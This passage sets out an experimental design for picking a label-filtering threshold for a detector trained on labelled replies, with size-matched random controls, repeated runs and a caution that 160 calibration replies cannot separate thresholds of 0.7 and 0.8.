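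To choose a threshold by how well the resulting detector performs, the company could train one detector on unfiltered labels and others on labels that pass thresholds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. It should compare them on the 160 calibration replies before adding any of those replies to the training data. For each threshold, it also needs a detector trained on a random sample of unfiltered labels, equal in size to the filtered set, to separate the effect of better labels from the effect of having fewer. Several training runs per setting would show how much the scores vary by chance. Because the calibration set is small, the company could identify a threshold that makes the detector much worse, but it couldn't reliably choose between 0.7 and 0.8.
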